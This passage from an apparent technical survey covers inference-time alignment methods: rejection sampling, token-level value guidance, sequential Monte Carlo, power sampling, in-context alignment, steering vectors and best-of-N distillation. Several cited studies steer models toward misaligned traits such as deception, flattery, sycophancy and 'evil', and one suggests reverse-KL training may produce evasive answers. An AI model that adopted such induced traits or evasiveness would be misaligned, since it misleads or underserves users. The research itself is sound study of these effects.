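Rejection sampling draws replies exactly from the target distribution, but the number of draws it needs is unpredictable. The model draws a reply, and a program accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise the model draws again. The expected number of draws is exp(r_max/λ)/Z(x). In the mushroom example at λ = 1, the program always accepts the third reply, accepts the second 37% of the time and the first 14% of the time, and needs 3.4 draws on average. At λ = 0.5 it needs 6.6. As λ approaches zero, the average approaches 10, because the program accepts almost nothing but the third reply, which the model draws one time in ten.

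The method's weak point is r_max, because a learned reward model often has no obvious maximum. At λ = 0.5, a guess that is two points too high multiplies the expected number of draws by e⁴, or about 55. If the guess is too low, the output no longer follows π*. A checker that passes or fails each reply avoids this problem, and the method then reduces to redrawing until a reply passes.

### Guiding the choice of each token

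Scoring only finished replies wastes computation on those that go wrong in the first sentence. Since a language model writes one token at a time, it would be better to steer each token. An exact rule for this exists. Write ψ(prefix) for the average of exp(r/λ) over all the ways π0 might complete a prefix. Then the target distribution's probability for the next token is

π*(next token) = π0(next token) · ψ(prefix with the token) / ψ(prefix without it)

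Before the first token, ψ equals Z(x). In the mushroom example at λ = 1, the reply can open with "Yes" or with "I can't tell". "Yes" has only one completion, with reward 0, so its ψ is 1. After "I can't tell", the model stops three times out of four (reward 1) and otherwise adds the advice about an expert (reward 2), so ψ is 0.75×2.72 + 0.25×7.39, or about 3.89. With Z at 2.15, the rule raises the probability of "I can't tell" from 0.40 to 0.72. After that opening, the rule raises the probability of adding the advice from 0.25 to 0.48. The product of these two raised probabilities is about 0.34, the target probability of the third reply.

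If ψ were known, one pass through the model would be enough to sample exactly from π*. But ψ is as hard to compute as Z(x), because it sums over every possible completion. Practical methods estimate it with a value model, a second network that takes a prefix and predicts how well the finished reply will score. Dai and Du count several existing tools as value models, including classifiers that predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have some attribute, and process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution. For a pass-or-fail reward and λ near zero, ψ is proportional to the chance that the model will complete the prefix correctly.

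Like a reward model, a value model shares its weights across all prompts, so it also has an amortization error. One can avoid this error by having the model complete each prefix several times and averaging exp(r/λ) over the completions. However, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with a reward based on the model's own likelihood, completions hundreds of tokens long differed by hundreds of nats, so the single best completion determined the whole average.

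Some methods don't use ψ and instead combine the next-token probabilities of several models. DExperts, for instance, multiplies the base model's probabilities by those of a model trained on wanted text, divides by those of a model trained on unwanted text, and rescales the results at each token so that they sum to one. Dai and Du show that sampling this way does not draw replies from the product of the models' distributions over whole replies, because the rescaling factor depends on the reply's earlier tokens.

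Suppose two models answer the mushroom question and both open with "No" or "Yes" half the time. After "No", both always continue "ask an expert". After "Yes", the first model continues "eat it raw" with probability 0.9 and "cook it well" with probability 0.1, and the second has these the other way round. The product of the two distributions strongly favours "No", because the models agree only there:

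| Reply | Product of whole-reply probabilities | Rescaled product | Token-by-token multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, ask an expert" | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Yes, eat it raw" | 0.0225 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| "Yes, cook it well" | 0.0225 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Multiplying two models' probabilities token by token fixes the opening of a reply before the models' disagreement about the ending appears. Rescaling the products also hides how little probability the two models jointly gave to either ending.

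### Sequential Monte Carlo

The information that rescaling discards is available while the text is being written, and sequential Monte Carlo uses it. The method keeps K partial replies, which statisticians call particles, and gives each a weight. At every step the model extends each particle by one token, drawn from some convenient distribution q, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by

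π0(token)·ψ(new prefix) / (q(token)·ψ(old prefix))

A particle gains weight when its new token is more probable under the target than under q. In the two-model example, the weighting factor is the total that the rescaling divides by. This total is 1 after "No" and 0.18 after "Yes", and weighting the even split by these numbers gives "No" its correct probability of 0.85.

After a while a few particles usually carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/ΣW², where the weights W add up to one. Four equal particles have an effective size of 4, but if one holds 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, it drops to 1.9. When the effective size falls below a set threshold, the program resamples by copying heavy particles, deleting light ones and making the weights equal again. At the end it replaces the estimated value with the true reward and returns one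 particle at random in proportion to weight. As K grows, the output converges to π* even if the value model is inaccurate, though a poor one requires far more particles. The program has to generate K replies and estimate a value for each particle at each step.

Beam search greedily keeps the K partial replies with the highest estimated values. It doesn't sample randomly, and it looks for a good reply rather than trying to match a distribution. Tree search can also go back and try another branch. These searches don't have to work token by token, which matters when a company sells access to a model that returns only text. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which trains a small scoring model to choose among whole sentences that a black-box model proposes.

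### Revising a draft with a Markov chain

All the methods so far generate replies from left to right. A Markov chain sampler instead writes a draft and revises it repeatedly, so it can undo an early mistake. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents one that needs no reward model, because the reward is the model's own log-probability, r = log π0(y|x). Putting that into the target formula with λ = 1/(α−1) gives the power distribution, proportional to π0(y|x)^α. At α = 4, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method adds no outside values and only makes the model's likely replies more likely, which helps when those are the good ones.

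Developers already sharpen models by lowering the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales. Karan and Du prove that this differs from the power distribution, which raises the probability of the whole reply to the power α and rescales, for much the same reason that token-by-token products go wrong. Dai and Du give an example in which a first token A leads to one completion of probability 0.4 and a first token B leads to three of probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3×0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Low temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely, even though the original model gives each reply that starts with B half the probability of the one that starts with A.

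The algorithm builds the reply in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a position in the text so far, uniformly at random. Keep everything before it and have the model rewrite the rest.
3. Replace the current text y with the rewritten text y′ with the acceptance probability below. Otherwise keep y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the reply is complete.

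The acceptance probability is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard tool in statistics since the 1950s:

A = min{1, [π0(y′|x)^α · q(y|y′)] / [π0(y|x)^α · q(y′|y)]}

Here q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The sum over all replies that makes the power distribution intractable is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the simplest case, where the rewrites come from π0 at ordinary temperature, the rule reduces to min{1, [π0(y′|x)/π0(y|x)]^(α−1)}. The program then always accepts a more likely text, and at α = 4 it accepts a text half as likely with probability 1/8. Occasionally accepting a less likely text lets the chain leave one that is good but not the best.

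The same scheme works with a learned reward. If the target is π* and the rewrites again come from π0, the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/λ)}. At λ = 1, a rewrite that scores one point lower is accepted 37% of the time. Karan and Du note that others had already used a chain steered by an external reward.

With ten revisions per block, the algorithm generates about 10·T²/(4B) tokens for a reply of T tokens in blocks of B. Karan and Du's replies averaged 679 tokens on competition mathematics, and at that length the algorithm generates 8.84 times as many tokens as the reply contains. This multiple doubles when the reply is twice as long. The wait is a bigger problem, because each revision has to finish before the next can begin. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found that the algorithm took 28 times as long as ordinary generation on a model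 with 7 billion parameters. Their own sequential Monte Carlo sampler for the same distribution took only 1.6 times as long, since all its particles advance together.

Both samplers are exact in the limit, but in practice they fell far short of it. Talwar and colleagues ran the chain for 400 steps and found that as α rose, it got stuck at high-probability texts and behaved almost like a search that accepts only improvements. In the sequential sampler with 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct prefixes. A simple rule that periodically kept the most likely partial replies recovered most of the gains. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights towards the power distribution, the trained model matched it far better than either sampler did. So per-query computation doesn't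 necessarily get closer to the target than amortization does, at least when the target is this sharp.

There are partial remedies. Azizi and colleagues raise α gradually from 1 as the reply grows, so that particles aren't discarded before they have explored different approaches. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a low-power chain, which moves around freely, alongside a high-power chain, and occasionally proposes swapping their texts. A swap can move the high-power chain to a region it would have been unlikely to reach through its own revisions.

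### Coverage

These methods can only return text that was generated as a candidate. Coverage, the total probability that the reference model gives to good replies, largely determines how much sampling it takes to find one. If that probability is p, the first good reply takes 1/p draws on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3/p.

| Probability of a good reply | Average draws to the first | Draws for a 95% chance | Chance of at least one in 64 draws |
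|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.006% |

A perfect reward model would not change any of these numbers.

The probability p suits a case where replies are simply good or bad. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a finer measure, the coverage profile. Take some policy π that behaves as wanted, and ask how often it writes a reply that is at least N times as probable under π as under the model:

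Cov_N = probability, over replies y from π, that π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ≥ N

In the mushroom example, a policy that always recommends the expert has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, so Cov_N is 1 up to N = 10 and 0 for larger N. Chen and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by roughly Cov_N, and that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

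They also show why the KL divergence is a poor substitute. If only the divergence is known, reducing the error to ε may take about exp(KL/ε) draws. With a divergence of 1 nat, an error of 0.1 would take about 22,000 draws, and an error of 0.05 would take almost 500 million. These are worst-case figures. When Chen and colleagues trained models on graph problems of different lengths, the divergence grew in proportion to length but the coverage profile did not, and best-of-N still worked.

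Soft best-of-N also depends on coverage, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) measures with C = Σ_y π*(y|x)²/π0(y|x). In terms of C, the general bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is log(1 + (C−1)/N). For the mushroom target, C is 1.8 at λ = 1 and rises towards 10 as λ shrinks and the target concentrates on the rarest of the three replies.

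Searching step by step can reduce the number of draws needed to find a rare good reply. Suppose a good reply consists of six steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. Only one in a million complete replies will be good, but a search that can recognise a good step needs about ten draws per step, or sixty short draws. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best candidate for each block generally matches best-of-N on whole replies with about a tenth as many draws. The saving depends on a value model that can tell good steps from bad before the reply is complete. It also disappears when a single step makes the reply rare, as when a model has almost never declined a certain kind of request.

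A good reply among the samples is useful only if the program can pick it out. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which keeps rising with the number of samples, from selection, which can stall. A test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs turns coverage into correct answers, but most requests have no such checker. If the program uses a majority vote instead, it returns the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the program more likely to return it.

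## Steering by prompts and activation vectors

In fixed steering, developers either put text, such as instructions or worked examples, before the user's question, or add a steering vector to the model's internal activations while it generates a reply. The model generates only one reply, whereas sampling and search generate many replies, or parts of replies, for each one the user sees.

Both methods share a fault with trained weights, which is that a developer chooses one intervention by looking at some prompts, and it then has to suit all the others. In the dog example, an intervention that multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the same factor on every question does best when it leaves them unchanged. The shortfall is then 0.120, the same as for the policy that doesn't distinguish carrots from grapes. Adding the sentence "Grapes are poisonous to dogs" to the prompt would do better, because the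 model processes it together with the question and can apply it only to grapes.

Fixed steering is easier to undo than training. Deleting the steering prompt, or setting the vector's strength to zero, restores the reference model exactly. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways of adapting a model, describes steering as local and reversible. The difference is smaller when developers train only a small set of added weights, because they can remove those too.

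### Worked examples in place of training

Some researchers have tried to replace alignment training entirely with prompts. They start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and often answers questions with repetitive nonsense. In-context alignment puts a few questions with good answers before the user's question, and the model continues the pattern. A well-known example, URIAL, contains three such pairs and a list of rules about being helpful, honest and harmless. In the paper that introduced it, base models prompted with URIAL performed about as well as instruction-tuned ones on the paper's own benchmark.

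Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. These are some of their results:

| Model | URIAL, first reply | Tuned version, first reply | URIAL, second reply | Tuned version, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
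| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt did worst on second replies, probably because its examples were all single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of 7.73.

The fine-tuned models had far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. On Mistral 7B, first replies were about equally good with up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning did clearly better on second replies, although none of its examples had a second turn. Adding more of the same examples to the prompt made second replies worse, until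 they fell below those of the base model with no prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect the model was copying the style of the examples too closely.

Part of URIAL's success did not depend on its examples. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 6.52 without any examples when they always chose the most likely token and penalized repetition, compared with 6.99 with all three. The examples mostly add a style of answering. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six examples, and still scored 6.98 when the researchers deleted the questions and kept the answers. Its score fell to 2.13 when they paired each answer with the wrong question.

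In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the URIAL prompt in turn and had GPT-4o grade the replies of Llama 2 models out of 5. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged at least 4.19 whenever the prompt included the examples, which was higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's best average without them, 3.81. The rules mattered less, but they illustrate a drawback of using one text for every query. Adding them to the formatted examples raised the small model's safety score from 4.75 to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness score from 4.29 to 4.05. Neither score fell on the large model.

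Leaving the weights alone seems to preserve factual knowledge better than changing them, though not reliably. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 36.3 without URIAL and 30.2 with it. Meta's chat version scored 21.8, and two versions that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned scored about 22 and 23. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, URIAL and the better fine-tuned version both scored about 34, and with a different alignment prompt, the smallest model scored below its chat version.

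These experiments, from 2024, used base models. Later comparisons mostly start from models that already follow instructions, so a prompt only has to change one aspect of their behaviour.

### How to compute a steering vector

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A steering vector is an estimate of how these numbers change when the model shows a certain behaviour. The usual recipe takes n questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. For honesty, the question could be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as y⁺ and "No" as y⁻. A program runs both versions through the model, records the activations a at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

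s = (1/n) · Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

When the model later answers a user, the program adds m·s to the activations at that layer, where the multiplier m sets the strength. Developers can also produce the contrast without supplying answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of prompts that put instructions or five demonstrations before the question, with one prompt encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it.

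Averaging gives one direction for all questions, even if the differences point in several. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and three questions gave these values:

| Question | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference | Difference · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (−2, 1) | −1 |

The steering vector is the mean difference, (1, 1). The last column gives the result of multiplying each difference by the vector, number by number, and adding the products. The total for question 3 is negative, which means the vector points away from the behaviour there, so adding it would probably make the behaviour less likely.

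Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B, using 250 questions for each, and tested them on 500 others. The vectors helped on average, but they made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Rewriting the contrasting prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven ways of producing them gave vectors that often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

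The vector had a larger effect and misfired less often when the activation differences from individual training questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour formed two well-separated clusters. Braun and colleagues measured this separation by comparing the distance between the clusters with the spread inside them. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found practically no correlation between separation and success across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045), which seems to contradict this result. But they used the average difference alone, and even a large average difference is of little use if individual questions scatter widely around it.

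### Prompts and vectors compared

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 targets at three levels of detail. A target at the broadest level might be to express enthusiasm. The middle level specifies how, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the finest level requires a particular word, such as "hooray". The researchers steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 4, for meeting the target, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three grades, averaged over all models and subject areas. The harmonic mean is low if any one grade is low.

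| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Vector trained on preference pairs | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompts did about equally well at every level. Both vectors matched a plain instruction on broad targets and did slightly worse on manner, but the mean-difference vector almost entirely failed on exact wording. Raising its strength often damaged the rest of the reply without producing the target word, "hooray". This is probably because the vector pushes equally hard at every token, while the word has to appear once, in a suitable place.

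The type of behaviour matters too. Bas and Novak compared vectors with prompts of the form "You are..." on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
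| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. That may be too general, because they steered at only one layer and acknowledge that other layers might suit some behaviours better. Vectors also scored much lower than prompts on relevance to the question (an average of 44, against about 80) and coherence (49 against 88). These averages cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so a carefully chosen strength might do better. They list fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it.

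Vectors have an advantage when the target goes against a model's habits. In the same study, vectors raised the tendency to make things up by over 60 points more than prompting did. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports a harmless example of this pattern in the format of mathematical answers. Prompts worked well when they asked for the answer in a box, which models tend to provide anyway, but vectors worked better when the answer had to be in plain text. Vectors also did better on safety, and prompts did well on sentiment and politeness.

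### Why prompts adapt to the query

A prompt is as fixed as a vector, but its effect on the model isn't. To write a token, each attention head in the model takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. If token j has weight a_j and value v_j, the head's output is

o = Σ_j a_j·v_j / Σ_j a_j

Adding a prompt token p adds one term to each sum. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing the activations of an existing token n can have exactly the same effect on a head. One way is to make the changed token contribute as much to each sum as both tokens would together, by giving it the weight a_n + a_p and the value (a_n·v_n + a_p·v_p)/(a_n + a_p). For example, if the existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and the prompt token would have weight 1 and value 4, the changed token gets weight 3 and value 2.

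But the weights depend on what the model is writing at that moment. Later in the reply they might be 1 for the existing token and 3 for the prompt token. The combined value should then be 3.25, but the vector still gives 2. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to how far the model's state is from the states where the match is exact. A longer prompt generally leaves fewer such states. Their proof holds the other activations fixed and covers one layer at a time, but measurements on OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern.

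Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the effect of a prompt directly. They ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, so they replaced it with

a′ = a + m·g(a)·s, where g(a) = max(0, w·a + b)

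The function g computes how strongly to steer at each token from the current activations. Training fits w, b and s so that the steered activations come close to those the prompt produces. The training data included only coherent replies in which the prompt had worked, so steering could outperform the prompt it imitates.

They tested this on three character traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) from the 2025 study *Persona Vectors*. Each score below is the trait's strength out of 100 when the method's replies are as coherent as the prompted ones.

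| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific steering, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
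| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

This result strongly challenges the earlier studies, which mostly tested weak vectors. Varying the strength by token helps considerably when steering a single layer. When steering every layer, constant vectors do nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from imitating the prompt throughout the network. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens that need it.

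Formatting instructions remained harder. Token-specific steering at every layer trailed the prompt on three of four models, by 14 percentage points on the largest model. Some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for that type of instruction can't represent. Combining steering with the prompt worked better than the prompt alone. On Mistral 7B, for example, adding one-layer token-specific steering to the prompt raised accuracy from 62% to 86% but lowered coherence from 82 to 76.

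Zhu and Zhu reduce the damage more simply, by steering only briefly. They apply an ordinary vector only at the last token of the user's prompt, or at that token and the next four. After a one-token push towards refusal, a model asked how to synthesize a dangerous opioid began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, short interventions often kept most of the control that constant steering gives and reduced general ability less. They also influenced the format of a final answer after long reasoning. The study doesn't show whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the text the model has already written.

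### Comparisons with fine-tuning

*Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty et al., 2025) offers some theory on how close prompts can come to fine-tuning. It considers a second model that rewrites each query before a frozen model answers it, which is more flexible than a fixed prompt, and derives an upper limit on how much less reward this setup earns than the target distribution. The main term is the highest possible reward times the total variation distance between the frozen model and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the mushroom example at λ = 1, the highest reward is 2 and the distance is 0.32, so the term is 0.64. But even without rewriting, the frozen model earns only 0.56 less than the target. The limit is therefore too loose to show whether prompts are good enough, and experiments are a better way to find out.

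On narrow targets with little data, prompts do well. The AxBench benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, with 72 training examples per concept, and scores replies from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept fluently while answering the question. Heyman and Vandeputte report these results, some of them from earlier papers:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
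| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Token-specific steering, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A version of LoRA trained on preference pairs scored 0.793 on the smaller model, higher than the prompt, but only 0.631 on the larger one. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found, that prompting can make better use of a few dozen examples than fine-tuning can. However, AxBench takes its concepts from features that an automated method found inside the models, so success there is weak evidence about values that a model should keep under pressure.

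*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pressure directly. The researchers trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on eleven personas such as sarcastic, loving and malicious. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A larger model wrote replies with these statements in its system prompt, and the model in training wrote replies without them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. This is close to context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. In a second stage, each model was trained on 12,000 texts in which it reflected on its own character or talked with a copy of itself.

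The researchers then tried to make the models drop each persona by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 ordinary prompts. They used a classifier to identify the persona from each reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt dropped it easily and often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors preserved the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but worked poorly on Qwen. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

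A judge model also rated the trained replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons on Llama, 93% on Qwen and 57% on Gemma, and more coherent than the vector-steered ones in 78%, 94% and 82%. These figures may overstate the advantage of training, because the judge had also written the preferred training replies. The vectors were also probably not the best available, since Maiya and colleagues computed them as the main direction of variation in the differences rather than the mean difference, and set their strengths by hand at 0.7, 4 and 525 for the three models.

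Trained models can also drift from their personas. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the user then asked the trained model to "tell me more". The classifier's score for recognising the persona, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first training stage alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. For the benign personas, training changed most benchmark scores little, but on Qwen it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55% to about 48%.

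Resistance to instructions can also be a disadvantage. One of the eight instructions in the role-play test asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which a user could reasonably want. A persona that persists despite that instruction protects a safety rule better than a prompt does, but it also makes an unwanted trait harder for the user to switch off.

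## Training the results of search into the weights

A developer who likes the replies that best-of-N or a long prompt produces can use them to train the model, so that a single pass should give a similar reply with less computation. Delay can be another reason to do this. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) deals with live voice conversations, where best-of-N doesn't work because every candidate must be complete before the program can choose one, and the listener needs to hear the first words at once. The researchers therefore paired the best and worst candidates and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

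In this kind of training, the sampler or the prompted model is the teacher and the trained model is the student. The student seldom matches the teacher exactly, and the training objective affects which mistakes the student makes.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

RLHF with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which is an average over the student's own replies. It is large when the student produces replies that are very improbable under the target π*, but it increases little if the student never produces some of the good replies. Fine-tuning on samples from the target minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which is an average over the target's replies. It is large when the student gives any of those replies a very low probability, but it doesn't penalize bad replies directly, because the samples don't include them.

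If the student can match the target, both divergences reach zero at the same point. The choice matters when it can't. Suppose a user asks how to take a painkiller, and there are two good answers: one tablet every four hours, or two tablets every eight hours. Two tablets every four hours would be an overdose, and one every eight hours would be too weak. As a crude stand-in for limited capacity, let the student choose the number of tablets and the interval independently. These are the best students under each objective:

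| Reply | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every four hours | 0.540 | 0.302 | 0.958 | 0.527 |
| Two every eight hours | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| One every eight hours (too weak) | 0.010 | 0.248 | 0.021 | 0.199 |
| Two every four hours (overdose) | 0.010 | 0.248 | 0.021 | 0.199 |
| *Forward KL from the target* | 0 | 0.59 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
| *Reverse KL from the target* | 0 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 1.04 |

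The forward-KL student gets the frequency of each part right, producing "one" and "four hours" 55% of the time each, but half of its replies are bad. The reverse-KL student produces a bad reply only 4% of the time, but it almost never produces the other good one, "two every eight hours". It could have settled on that reply instead, a slightly worse local optimum, if training had started near it. For this question the reverse KL is clearly safer. Losing a good reply would matter more if the two replies suited different users.

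A real language model can make the interval depend on the number of tablets, so it doesn't have this limitation. Its limits come more from sharing weights across prompts. If a student can't tell two prompts apart, training with the forward KL produces the average of the two targets, and training with the reverse KL produces their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. For example, a student might confuse the questions about dogs eating carrots and grapes, with "Ask a vet" added as a third possible reply. Suppose the target for carrots is 60% "Yes", 1% "No" and 39% "Ask a vet", and the target for grapes is 1% "Yes", 60% "No" and 39% "Ask a vet". The forward-KL student says "Ask a vet" 39% of the time and splits the rest evenly between "Yes" and "No", while the reverse-KL student says "Ask a vet" 72% of the time. Reverse-KL training favours replies that are acceptable for every prompt the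 model confuses, which may be one source of evasive answers.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to train on search results is to draw several replies to each training prompt, keep those that a checker accepts or a reward model ranks highest, and fine-tune on them as if people had written them. Meta trained Llama 2 partly this way. Sessa and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the best of N replies minimizes the forward KL divergence to the best-of-N distribution.

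The model learns nothing from a prompt on which every draw fails. Suppose the reference model answers half of the training prompts correctly 50% of the time, and the other half only one time in a thousand. With 64 draws per prompt, a prompt from the harder half yields no example 94% of the time. If the program keeps every accepted reply, 99.8% of the training set comes from the easier half. Choosing the reply that a reward model ranks highest always yields an example, but on a hard prompt all 64 replies are usually wrong, so the chosen one is too.

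Imitation also did poorly in direct comparisons. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on best-of-N samples in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and found that this gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model.

### Best-of-N distillation

Two methods from 2024 aim at the best-of-N distribution π_N more carefully. Variational best-of-N, which Amini and colleagues introduced, minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_N). They also derive a simpler lower bound on the objective, which worked about as well in training:

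(N−1)·E_π[log F(r(x,y))] − KL(π‖π0)

As before, F is the probability that a fresh reply from the reference model scores lower than a given reply. The program estimates F before training by drawing replies from the reference model for each prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, a statistical test found a difference between estimates from 5 draws and estimates from 600 draws for 6% of prompts, and for none when the 5 draws were increased to 250. N appears only as a coefficient, so training towards best-of-100 takes no more computation than training towards best-of-4. However, an estimate from 250 draws can't rank replies that beat all 250 against each other.

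BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted sum of both directions, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1−β)·KL(π_N‖π) + β·KL(π‖π_N)

The first term amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-N samples, and the second to reinforcement learning with the log-quantile as the reward. Setting β = 0.5 gives the equal mix in the painkiller table.

Sessa and colleagues tested how close one reply from the student comes to real best-of-N. They trained a T5 model to summarize news articles, with N = 8, and measured both divergences from π_N directly during training. Training on one direction alone left the other divergence higher, while the equal mix kept both low. The equal mix also reached about the same reward quantile as the reverse KL alone, and the forward KL alone reached a lower one. The equal mix did better here than in the painkiller example, presumably because the T5 model was much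 less constrained. The paper plots the divergences over training but doesn't give final values.

Amini and colleagues compared rewards instead. In their first task, a GPT-2 model continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Best-of-N itself did best. Among the trained models, they looked for those that no other beat on both reward and divergence from the reference model. Variational best-of-N produced half of these, PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF) a third, and DPO a tenth. When they used win rate instead of average reward, variational best-of-N again produced half, but DPO's share rose to 42% and PPO's fell to 4%.

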